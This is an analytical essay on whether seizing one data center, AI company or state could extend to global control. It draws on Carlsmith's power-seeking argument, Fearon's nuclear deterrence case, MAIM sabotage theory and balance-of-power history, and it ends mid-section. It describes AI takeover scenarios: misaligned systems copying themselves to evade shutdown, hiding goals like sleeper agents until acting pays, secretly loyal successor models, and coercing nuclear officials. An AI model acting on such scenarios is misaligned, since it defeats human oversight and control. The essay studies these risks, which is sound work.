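# Why capturing one state or laboratory may not scale to global control

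## The objection and the assumptions it rests on

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe include a seizure of power. In some, an AI system with goals its developers never intended takes control of the institution that runs it. In others, a few people seize power using AI that obeys them. The seizure tends to begin in one place, such as a data center, a company or a government, and proponents of these accounts often argue that this first step could be easy. A usurper once needed willing soldiers, clerks and engineers, but needs far fewer supporters if AI systems can do that work.

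A common objection is that capturing one state or laboratory would not bring control of the world, because power is divided among many states, alliances and companies. Whoever captured one would still have to deal with the others, which have armies, courts, money and their own reasons to resist. If so, the ease of the first capture is poor evidence of how likely global control is. Writers who worry about AI reply that these seemingly separate institutions depend on the same few suppliers, that very few places build the most capable AI, or that a large enough technological lead would make the number of opponents irrelevant. Both sides usually leave their assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to see where they disagree.

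### Terms

To *capture* an institution is to gain effective control over what it does, openly or covertly. The captor may be a person, a group or an AI. A company is captured, for example, if compromised AI systems steer its work while its managers believe they are in charge. A *centre of power* is a state, alliance, company or other body that can in practice act on its own decision and with its own resources. A chip manufacturer with no army may therefore be a centre of power, but a ministry that cannot act without the president's signature is not.

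Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, traced the word *polycentric* to essays that Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, published as *The Logic of Liberty* (1951). Polanyi distinguished two ways of organising a social task. In a directed order, a superior commands subordinates and, in the extreme case, can order one to destroy another. In a polycentric order, many participants act independently and adjust to one another within general rules. Polanyi had scientists in mind. Aligica and Tarko (2012) explain in *Polycentricity* that he thought science succeeds because researchers choose their own work in pursuit of a shared ideal that no authority could impose.

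In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, applied the idea to city government. They described the overlapping towns, counties and special districts of an American metropolitan area as a polycentric political system, meaning one with many centres of decision that are formally independent of each other. Reformers of the time considered the same arrangement chaotic. Elinor Ostrom, his wife and colleague, studied the idea in the field, looking at police departments and later at fisheries, forests and irrigation. She received the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009.

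The word "formally" matters because Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren left open whether such centres really function independently. In a passage quoted by McGinnis (2015) in *Recognizing Varieties of Polycentric Governance*, they called this "an empirical question in particular cases". Vincent Ostrom added that a metropolitan area can have polycentric government only so long as no single set of decision makers dominates all the decision-making structures. It would therefore be circular to argue that nobody can dominate the world because it is polycentric, since a dominated world would no longer be polycentric. The term also fits the world of states imperfectly, because Aligica and Tarko include an overarching set of rules in their definition and international law is a thin version of that. McGinnis uses a plainer term, multiplicity, for the number of autonomous units alone. The objection requires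 little more than multiplicity, provided the units are in fact autonomous.

To control the world, the captor would need a *decisive strategic advantage*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level required depends on the setting. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have been sufficient in the year 1000 but might not be today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, so an AI could conceivably wreck civilisation without being able to rule it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger pimpale finds Bostrom's wording too broad to test and proposes a narrower version, in which an actor has the advantage if it can, and plausibly would, stop everyone else from developing stronger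 technology while continuing to develop its own. A captor could meet this narrower standard without governing countries such as Brazil or India, as long as it kept them from catching up.

### Three targets, and who stands outside each

The main difference between taking over a data center, a company and a state is who is left to respond, but people discussing takeover often treat the three as interchangeable.

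Someone who captures a data center controls its processors and the models running on them. Almost everyone else remains outside their control, including the company that owns the models, the police, the army and every other data center. The operator can still cut the power or the network connection, and the building cannot move. An AI that has left the data center is harder to stop. Joseph Carlsmith (2021) points out in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that a system that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers might be quite difficult to eradicate. The response would then have to extend across companies and borders.

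Someone who captures a company gains its research staff (human or otherwise), money, products and customers' trust. They still face rival companies, suppliers and, above all, a state with courts and armed force. But they could get past the state without fighting it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a scenario in which a chief executive replaces employees with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation builds the one after it, and eventually the armed forces buy and deploy the result. Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is meant to prevent someone who controls one company from gaining control of the state this way.

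In her 1997 essay *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom wrote that one strength of polycentric government is that people can call on larger systems when small ones fail, and on smaller systems when large ones fail. A captured data center or company still has larger systems above it. No larger system stands above a state, so if one is captured, outside help can come only from other states, their alliances, and foreign companies that may not want to get involved.

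Resistance may also come from inside the captured state. *Polycentrism*, a short account on a Tufts University site, describes every political system, including dictatorships, as having more centres of power than the phrase "the government" implies. Forethought agrees that even dictators currently need soldiers, officials and workers, but expects that advanced AI could remove that need. It adds that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Those coups show that a small force can take a state if the rest of that state stands aside, but they do not show whether other states would do the same.

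### From local power to everyone's disempowerment

Capturing one institution and extending control to the rest are separate steps, and arguments that the first is easy do not apply to the second. Carlsmith's report is useful because it makes the second step its own premise and assigns it a probability.

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, persuasion and the like), that make plans, and that understand what power would get them. Carlsmith assigns six probabilities, each conditional on the claims before it:

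1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity (40%).
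6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall figure to more than 10%.

The polycentric objection is in effect a reason to assign the scaling premise a lower probability. On the 2021 figures, the probabilities of the four premises before it multiply to about 13.5%. The overall probability would be about 13% if scaling were certain, but about 1.3% if it had a one-in-ten chance. Two readers who agree on everything else in the report could therefore reach answers that differ by a factor of ten.

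Carlsmith gives reasons on both sides. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina but far short of disempowering everyone, which leaves room for correction, especially if AI improves gradually. Accidents could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and defenders would have their own AI. A system seeking power would need computing hardware, money and perhaps factories and laboratories, and the larger installations are hard to hide. On the other side, damage on that scale would mean that many people with strong incentives to prevent it had already failed. The 40% is a personal judgement about a situation nobody has observed, and Carlsmith calls the estimates unstable, so the analysis of what scaling requires is more useful than the figure.

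Carlsmith's premise includes the words "in aggregate", so it does not require one captor working outward from one place, which is the usual assumption behind the polycentric objection. Humanity could lose control to many AI systems that compete with one another, much as chimpanzees have lost control of their fate to humans although no single human rules the world. If developers everywhere used training methods with the same flaw, centres of power might fall separately to different AI systems, leaving the world with many centres but none under human control.

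### The argument in four premises

Suppose, then, that a captor holds one centre. The objection can take the following form:

1. *Independence.* The other centres do not rely, for their ability to act, on the captured centre or on anything else the captor controls.
2. *Notice.* They learn of the capture while a response could still work.
3. *Means.* They have enough power to contain or reverse it.
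4. *Will.* Enough of them choose to use that power.
5. Therefore the capture of one centre does not become control of all of them.

The premises need not hold for every centre. A few capable and determined centres might be enough. But the argument depends on all four premises together, so a critic has to refute only one. Doing so would remove this reason for expecting a takeover to fail, but it wouldn't prove that the takeover would succeed, since the captor could still blunder, quarrel with allies or lose to another captor.

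The reply about common suppliers challenges the assumption that governments are independent of one another. Two governments may have separate constitutions and armies but use the same cloud service, buy chips from the same manufacturer and use AI from the same laboratory. McGinnis's account of polycentric systems helps explain why this is normal. It defines these systems as having some overlap between jurisdictions, which means that they share people, resources or institutions. The overlap lets the centres coordinate, but it may also help someone who captures one centre to capture the next. If independence fails, the other assumptions can fail too, because a government that relies on compromised AI to detect intruders may not notice them, and one that relies on compromised weapons may be unable to resist.

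Very few organisations build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given date, and this counts against two premises of the objection. One is that the centres are independent of each other, since everyone else depends on those few organisations. The other is that the remaining centres have the means to respond. If the captor holds one of the frontier developers, most of those centres have to respond with inferior tools. How much this weakens the second premise depends on how quickly they could catch up.

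Secrecy could keep others from noticing a capture in time. Carlsmith argues that a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, because open power-seeking would not yet be worth the risk of correction. Forethought makes a similar argument about secret loyalties, and cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Those demonstrations show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it could survive years of inspection by rival states. pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which still work when everyone knows of them, from covert ones, which opponents can neutralise once they find out. A secret drone swarm in an AI laboratory, for example, is useful only while the state is unaware of it. Captors who rely on covert means may therefore lose simply by being noticed. How soon others must notice also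 depends on how long the captor must hold the AI before the advantage becomes decisive, whether that is the few hours open to a rogue employee or the few days of a military coup.

Another reply is that a large lead could give one actor the means to overcome the other centres, even if they were fully independent, informed and united. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI systems can do AI research themselves, whoever is ahead improves faster than those behind, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader would use that lead to develop new weapons and defences, such as drone swarms, missile shields, or cyberattacks that disable an opponent's ability to retaliate. It could then neutralise every rival quickly and with little loss to itself. The paper collects these claims from experts' published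 statements, so it is evidence that experts hold the view, but not much evidence that the view is true.

pimpale collects several answers from critics. Building a new weapon takes energy, materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence. Armed forces need time to adopt it, and it may not work in the field. The victim may still be able to retaliate, especially with nuclear weapons. Secrets also leak. pimpale expects current kinds of AI systems to take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, rather than the hours or weeks that earlier writers imagined. Several projects could then advance together, with none far ahead. However, Carlsmith notes that when progress is very rapid, even a short lead in time can mean a large gap in ability.

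Will is the least discussed premise. People can see a danger and fail to act on it. Carlsmith's example is climate change, which is still a growing problem even though the greenhouse effect was first calculated in 1896 and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. A captor might also give others little reason to fight. Carlsmith notes that an AI system could gain power mainly by peaceful means, by selling goods and services that people want, and that humans might come to share power with it because removing it would require too great a sacrifice. On the other hand, governments have held back from technologies they might have been expected to pursue, such as human cloning, and by 2021 fewer states had acquired nuclear weapons than Carlsmith thinks an observer in 1950 would have predicted.

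### What independence is worth

Elinor Ostrom's 1997 essay applies the same reasoning to fisheries. If every change to fishing rules has a one in ten chance of being a mistake, and a single agency sets the rules for a whole coast, one change in ten will fail for the whole coast. If several "genuinely independent" authorities each set their own rules, each will still fail as often, but they will very rarely all fail at once.

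The same reasoning applies to centres of power. Every number from here on is illustrative, chosen to show how the argument behaves, and none is an estimate. Suppose there are five centres, and a captor who tries for each of them succeeds with probability 0.3, whatever happens elsewhere. The chance of taking all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.0024, roughly one in 400. Now suppose that all five use one supplier, that the captor compromises this supplier with probability 0.2, and that doing so opens all of them. If the supplier holds out, the captor has to try the five separately as before. Writing s for the chance of compromising the supplier, p for the chance of taking any one centre separately and n for the number of centres, the chance of taking them all is

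s + (1 − s) × p^n = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0024 ≈ 0.20.

That is more than eighty times the earlier figure, and the difference comes from the centres falling together. In this example the supplier also raises the risk to each centre from 0.3 to 0.44. But if the risk to each is held at 0.3, with the supplier accounting for part of it, the probability that all five fall is still 0.20.

| Illustrative assumption | Chance that every centre falls |
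|---|---|
| Five independent centres, 0.3 each | 0.0024 |
| Ten independent centres, 0.3 each | 0.000006 |
| Five centres and a shared supplier (0.2) | 0.20 |
| Ten centres and a shared supplier (0.2) | 0.20 |
| Five centres, each capture makes the next easier (0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.85, 0.95) | 0.085 |
| Five centres, each capture halves the chance of the next, starting from 0.3 | 0.000002 |

Doubling the number of centres greatly reduces the chance of capturing all of them if they are independent, but makes almost no difference if they share a supplier, because that chance can't fall below the chance of compromising the supplier. Anyone who defends the objection by pointing to the large number of states is therefore assuming that those states are independent, even if they don't say so.

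The last two rows show that "independent" is ambiguous. In probability theory, events are independent when the occurrence of one leaves the chance of the others unchanged. Centres of power that watch each other are not independent in that sense, and the objection would be weaker if they were. Under its premises about notice, means and will, the first capture puts everyone else on guard, which makes the next one harder. This dependence can push the total far below 0.0024. Dependence has the opposite effect if a captor uses the resources of each conquest to make the next one. Much of the dispute is about which effect would be stronger.

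The arithmetic counts only cases where all five fall, but a captor may need fewer. If any three of the five were enough to dominate the rest, the chance with full independence would be about 0.16, which is too high to be reassuring. Ostrom's fishing authorities also fail by accident, whereas a captor would search for the one mistake that would ruin them all. The captor would presumably target the supplier that gives access to the most targets, so the rate at which suppliers break down by chance is a poor guide to s. Owners and governments may guard such a supplier more closely for the same reason.

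### Which evidence bears on which premise

The facts relevant to independence are mostly industrial: who makes the chips, who runs the data centers, whose models governments and companies use, and how quickly a customer could switch. Past outages and deliberate cut-offs show how far the effects of a single fault have spread. They need careful interpretation because the example above assumed command of governments, and a fault that disables five governments at once doesn't give anyone command of them.

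Evidence on whether others would notice comes from attempts to find hidden loyalties or deception in AI systems, from how long past intrusions went undiscovered, and from exercises in which officials must work out what is happening from partial information. The claim that others would have the means to resist draws on strategic theory, particularly on whether nuclear forces would survive a first strike, on models of how far one country or company could outgrow the rest, and on measurements of the gap between the leading AI developers and their followers. Evidence on whether they would be willing to resist comes from the historical record of how states responded when one of them tried to dominate the others, and from simulations in which people playing governments decide whether to resist. The historical record is also relevant to means, since some would-be conquerors faced opponents who were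 willing to fight but too weak to win.

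## What strategic theory says about rivals' power to resist

Whether other states could resist someone who had captured a great power depends heavily on nuclear weapons. A state has a *secure second strike* if it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack. Conquering such a state is extremely dangerous, however strong the attacker is. If these states keep their ability to retaliate despite advanced AI, whoever captured the United States or China would still face several opponents they could not safely invade. The number of opponents may matter much less if AI removes that ability.

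James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, expects AI to leave rivals' power to resist unchanged. He argues this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the American research organisation RAND. Fearon writes about rivalry between states, mainly the United States and China, and does not discuss what happens if someone captures one of them. But he intends the argument to hold for any AI, from current systems to superintelligence, so it bears directly on whether a captor's rivals would have the means to resist.

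### Why a weak state can deter a strong one

For most of history an army had to defeat the opposing army before it could inflict its worst harm on the civilians behind it. Nuclear weapons changed that, as the strategist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s. A country losing on the battlefield can still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon adds that no reliable defence exists, and that an attacker can't count on destroying the weapons first if their owner has taken care to protect them.

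North Korea is the main example. Its population is less than half of South Korea's, 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with any of theirs. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its nuclear arsenal makes an invasion very unlikely. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make the Kim regime abandon its nuclear programme. Fearon concludes that even if AI made one country enormously richer than the rest, that country could not use its wealth to conquer a nuclear-armed opponent.

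Nuclear states can still fight each other, but strength is less decisive when they do. Fearon compares a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A serious conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons, and a side that is losing on the ground can still raise its bid. How much each side cares about the outcome then matters at least as much as how strong it is, so a weaker side that cares more may outbid a stronger rival.

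In a struggle over world domination, the states that would lose their independence have an advantage, since they could hardly have more at stake. The advantage may be small, though, because a usurper who expected prison or death after a defeat might be just as determined.

### What AI would have to change

According to Fearon, AI could end this state of affairs only if it made possible either a first strike that disarmed a nuclear opponent or a near-perfect defence against nuclear attack.

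In a disarming strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as intended. As an illustration, if the attack had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. A real attacker would build in spares and might do far better, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell how much better. The attack would happen only once, and nobody can rehearse it at full scale. AI might improve the simulations, but without real trials it would be very hard to tell whether they had become more accurate or more misleading.

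Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim in the 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. Finding hidden weapons requires sensor fusion, which combines readings from many instruments into one picture of what is where. According to Fearon's summary, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could solve the sensor fusion problem posed by a disarming strike, and that a defender can make it even harder by adding decoys. If so, a more intelligent AI would not help. However, results of this kind often concern exact solutions or the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with an approximate picture. That picture would have to be very accurate, because a few overlooked warheads could destroy several cities.

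Some limits on prediction apply at any level of intelligence. If a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, an AI cannot know the result before the order goes out. In Fearon's view, an AI also could not predict an event that depends on countless interactions nobody has observed, such as whether a particular war will turn nuclear.

An AI might instead hack the systems through which leaders order a launch. Fearon replies that governments can cut these systems off from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now, and can protect the remaining radio links with encryption and printed tables of random codes. The damage would also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim restored its communications.

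Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles and weapons that travel part of the way in orbit can change course unpredictably, and decoys multiply the objects a defender has to track. Even a defence that stopped every missile would not stop a bomb delivered another way. Smugglers bring large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out, so a state that feared a rival's missile defence might smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory and hide them near cities. Ukraine has already smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to strike its airfields. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defence, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such a defence could not intercept.

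These countermeasures take time, so the argument is weakest if AI advances too fast for states to adopt them. Fearon accepts that AI could make existing nuclear forces more vulnerable, and that the race to restore their security might itself be dangerous. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, illustrates how fast the problem could grow by imagining that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Before the last of twelve planned American missile submarines was deployed, sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life. This example is not a forecast, and none of the security experts interviewed for the paper felt able to predict how AI would change relations between states.

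AI would also help those who hide. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, describes fake images inserted into satellite feeds and underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine. On this view, any lead that hiders or finders gained would probably be brief and hard to measure while it lasted. A captor planning a disarming strike would have to recognise when finding had the lead and act before that changed.

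### The case for an overwhelming lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

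Aschenbrenner thinks such a lead would probably overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the rival's territory, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. If AI improved fast enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

The Gulf War is weak evidence for this. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the war was a wrestling match in Fearon's sense, and the coalition had already built its equipment and trained its crews when the war began. Aschenbrenner also cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which defenders intercepted a reported 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the 1% that got through would have caused three nuclear explosions. The argument therefore depends on the robot factories, which would make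 interception far more thorough, and on weapons that nobody has yet invented.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of advantage. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI work at Meta.) With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents without threatening their nuclear forces, for example by destroying their critical infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, leaving its rivals at its mercy. As in the dominance doctrine, a state would reach a monopoly by using AI to do AI research. Hendrycks and his colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development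 would fit into one year.

Building and adopting new weapons would still take time, as pimpale notes, and Fearon adds that every stage involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests. A captor might avoid some of that delay by replacing those people with obedient AI systems, as in Forethought's coup scenarios, but might have to finish the work before anyone noticed.

A more sweeping reply is that nobody can set limits on what a superintelligence could do. The political scientists Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh write that it would have powers "that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), and compare humans wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

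Fearon calls arguments of this type "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI is assumed to be able to do anything physics permits, no defence is worth discussing and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research everywhere. He prefers to ask what a superintelligence could not do. Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

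Failure to imagine an attack is poor evidence against it. But the gorilla comparison shows only that a superintelligence might find a way, not how likely that is or how long it would take. Some limits also apply to every intelligence. Humans easily outwit gorillas, for example, but cannot predict a coin toss any better than gorillas can. The comparison is more persuasive for a superintelligence that has had years to experiment and build than for one that has to defeat several nuclear powers soon after its creation.

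### Deterring a bid for dominance by sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence would give one state a decisive military advantage only if that state's military power grew extremely fast and it could overcome nuclear deterrents. Slower growth would let other states keep up. Rivals could also interfere before the state gained that advantage, if they saw early enough where its project was heading.

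Hendrycks and colleagues turn this possibility into a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A state that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would fear that the rival might use the system to dominate it or might lose control of the system. Either outcome could threaten the state's survival, so it would sabotage the project first. If every state expected such sabotage, none would try for a monopoly.

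The sabotage would escalate by steps:

1. Spies gather information about the rival's projects.
2. Agents and hackers secretly damage a training run, so that the resulting AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable data centers or the power stations that supply them.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the buildings.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that a project could not easily protect itself. Burying a large data center would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders or hackers could still get in. They argue that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers but needs upkeep. They say states should tell one another what would provoke each step, build data centers far from cities, and allow inspections that separate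 dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

If this worked, it would strongly support the premises of notice, means and will in the polycentric objection. Critics have raised doubts about each.

Detection is difficult because nothing obvious marks the arrival of superintelligence. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still did not believe the evidence, according to the Modern War Institute article. AI is unlikely to have any equivalent of the filters. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) discusses this problem alongside an earlier proposal to bomb data centers that broke an international moratorium. Such schemes assume there is some level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time.

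Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who helped start the debate, reviews it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He notes that a developer could increase its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. But an unclear limit can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. The first acts of sabotage could also show where the limit lies.

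Timing further narrows the opportunity for sabotage. If AI improved very suddenly, rivals might not understand what was happening until it was too late to act. If it improved slowly, they could catch up by copying or stealing the technology, so no one would gain a decisive lead and sabotage would be unnecessary. Delaney, like pimpale, expects the transition to take months or years, which would probably give China time to notice an American lead and respond. But that estimate applies to a project that a rival is already watching. Someone who captured an established laboratory and hid its change of purpose could use up much of that time before anyone had a reason to look.

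The threat must also be credible. The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, citing work by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND on the risk of preventive attacks on AI projects. They accept that a government might still take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A target could also mistake the threat for a bluff. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence.

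Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage would start with cyberattacks, which states already carry out against one another. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that if an attack costs very little, even a small chance of success may justify trying it. Many such attacks are also hard to trace, so it is difficult to deter them by threatening to retaliate. Threats of the least violent sabotage are therefore the most believable, but it is unclear whether such sabotage could stop a determined project.

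Abecassis and Delaney also doubt that governments would have the foresight to consider such drastic action, as does Peter Wildeford, Delaney's co-author on *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja disagree in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect national security establishments to understand the stakes, and think that even a country's allies would have good reason to worry if it let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

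Delaney puts rough numbers on the dispute, taking the case in which the United States leads and China responds:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attack | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |
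| All three | about 25% |

These are one person's judgements, and other writers differ widely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. But Delaney's breakdown shows where people can disagree. Someone who accepts Fearon's argument should give the first claim a lower probability, because China would have less to fear if it were confident in its second-strike capability.

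Fearon's argument and the argument for MAIM thus apply in different circumstances. Rivals can resist conquest without sabotaging anyone if their nuclear deterrents will survive superintelligence, but they have a strong reason to act while the deterrents still work if those deterrents will later fail. Rivals that trust a deterrent that is about to fail would neither attack in time nor be able to retaliate afterwards. Wrongly expecting a deterrent to fail could also be disastrous. Patell and Guest think that a decisive strategic advantage may well be impossible, but that fear of one could still lead a government to start a preventive war.

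They suggest that the United States could reduce this fear by committing not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. One obstacle is that a state's intentions can change when its leaders do, so a sincere promise today may mean little later. Capture is an extreme case of this, because the old government's promise would not reassure rivals who suspected that someone else was now in charge.

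MAIM also assumes that the competitors are states. If an AI or a group of insiders captured a laboratory in the United States, a foreign government that bombed its data centers would be attacking the United States. The American government might permit the strike if it were still independent and knew about the capture. Otherwise, American nuclear weapons would protect the laboratory even though it had none of its own. If the captor were an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, destroying the data centers might not be enough to stop it.

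### What deterrence leaves uncovered

A nuclear arsenal protects whoever controls it. Outsiders cannot safely invade North Korea to remove the Kim family, and they could not safely invade a captured United States or China to remove a usurper. By Fearon's argument, other nuclear powers would therefore have a good chance of holding out against a captor but a poor chance of reversing the capture. This could lead to a long standoff in which the captor kept the resources of a great power and continued to develop AI.

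Deterrence also works best against an attack that comes from outside. In one of Fearon's imagined exchanges, an AI finds a way to extort or brainwash the people who run a country's nuclear forces, or even its leaders. He offers no countermeasure and remarks that nuclear weapons might not then be among the five worst problems. He considers near-universal mind control fanciful, but covert capture requires much less. A few compromised officials, or AI systems with hidden loyalties in the chain of command, could stop a government from recognising its attacker or ordering a response.

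Fearon expects subversion to be one of the worst effects of AI on national security, along with easier access to biological and chemical weapons. He foresees influence campaigns that make people trust one another less and leave governments less able to act, but he doubts that such campaigns could bring a whole population round to one view. This distrust could weaken a country's will to resist a captor abroad, though it would not put the country under the captor's control.

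A nuclear arsenal can deter invasion, but it can't stop a state from being eclipsed economically. North Korea, for example, has remained poor and isolated behind its deterrent. A captor might leave every nuclear state unconquered while supplying the chips, software and medicines they all relied on, and then set conditions for continued supply. Fearon argues that a nuclear state can resist coercion on matters it considers vital by threatening to raise the risk of war. But that threat is believable only if the demand is serious enough to justify it, and few people would believe a threat of nuclear war over the price of computing power. A captor who made many small demands might never make one worth such a risk. By pimpale's narrower standard, the captor would only need to keep the others from catching up.

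Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Fearon accepts that AI could make conventional attacks on the others more effective, as drones did when Azerbaijan conquered Nagorno-Karabakh. But he guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. Some states without nuclear weapons, such as Japan and Germany, rely on an American promise to defend them. Whoever captured the United States would control the weapons behind that promise and could decide whether to keep it.

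Finally, the theory of deterrence concerns human governments, which want to survive and to keep their cities. Fearon lists AI systems that act as independent agents among the security problems others have raised, and says he has no considered view on them. A misaligned AI might not care about cities, but it would probably still need chips, electricity and a means of repair. A nuclear war could destroy all of these, so a threat of retaliation might restrain it for a time. How long would depend on how soon it could spread those resources beyond its rivals' reach, and on whether it preferred a safe but limited position to a gamble on complete control.

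## Historical attempts to extend control from one centre to many

Before 1945 no state could deter a much stronger enemy by threatening to destroy its cities, so a state too weak to win alone needed allies. *Balance-of-power theory* holds that such a state would usually find them. In the version that the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz published in 1979, states want to survive and have no government above them to protect them, so they form alliances or build up their own armies and economies to resist any state that grows strong enough to dominate the rest. If the theory is right, anyone who captured a great power and used it to try to subdue the others would provoke enough resistance to be defeated.

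Modern Europe seems to fit the theory, since the Habsburgs, Napoleon and Hitler all failed to take over the continent. But scholars developed the theory to explain Europe, so Europe's history cannot show whether it holds elsewhere.

### A test outside Europe

Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007), in *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, examined eight cases spanning more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency towards balance. The cases are Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Greek states facing Rome around 200 BCE, Rome's own expansion, ancient India, ancient China, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) present the same research at book length in *The Balance of Power in World History*.

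Kaufman and colleagues counted a group of states as a system if each had to take the others' behaviour into account. Most such systems fall between full independence and a single empire, so the researchers treated domination as a matter of degree. They defined hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and asked how much of the system a state controlled in this way. They classed a system as hierarchical once one state dominated most of it politically and militarily. The Roman world qualifies, although the Parthian Empire and many German tribes remained outside Roman control. This standard is lower than the complete domination in Bostrom's definition, so some of the hegemonies in the study still had serious rivals.

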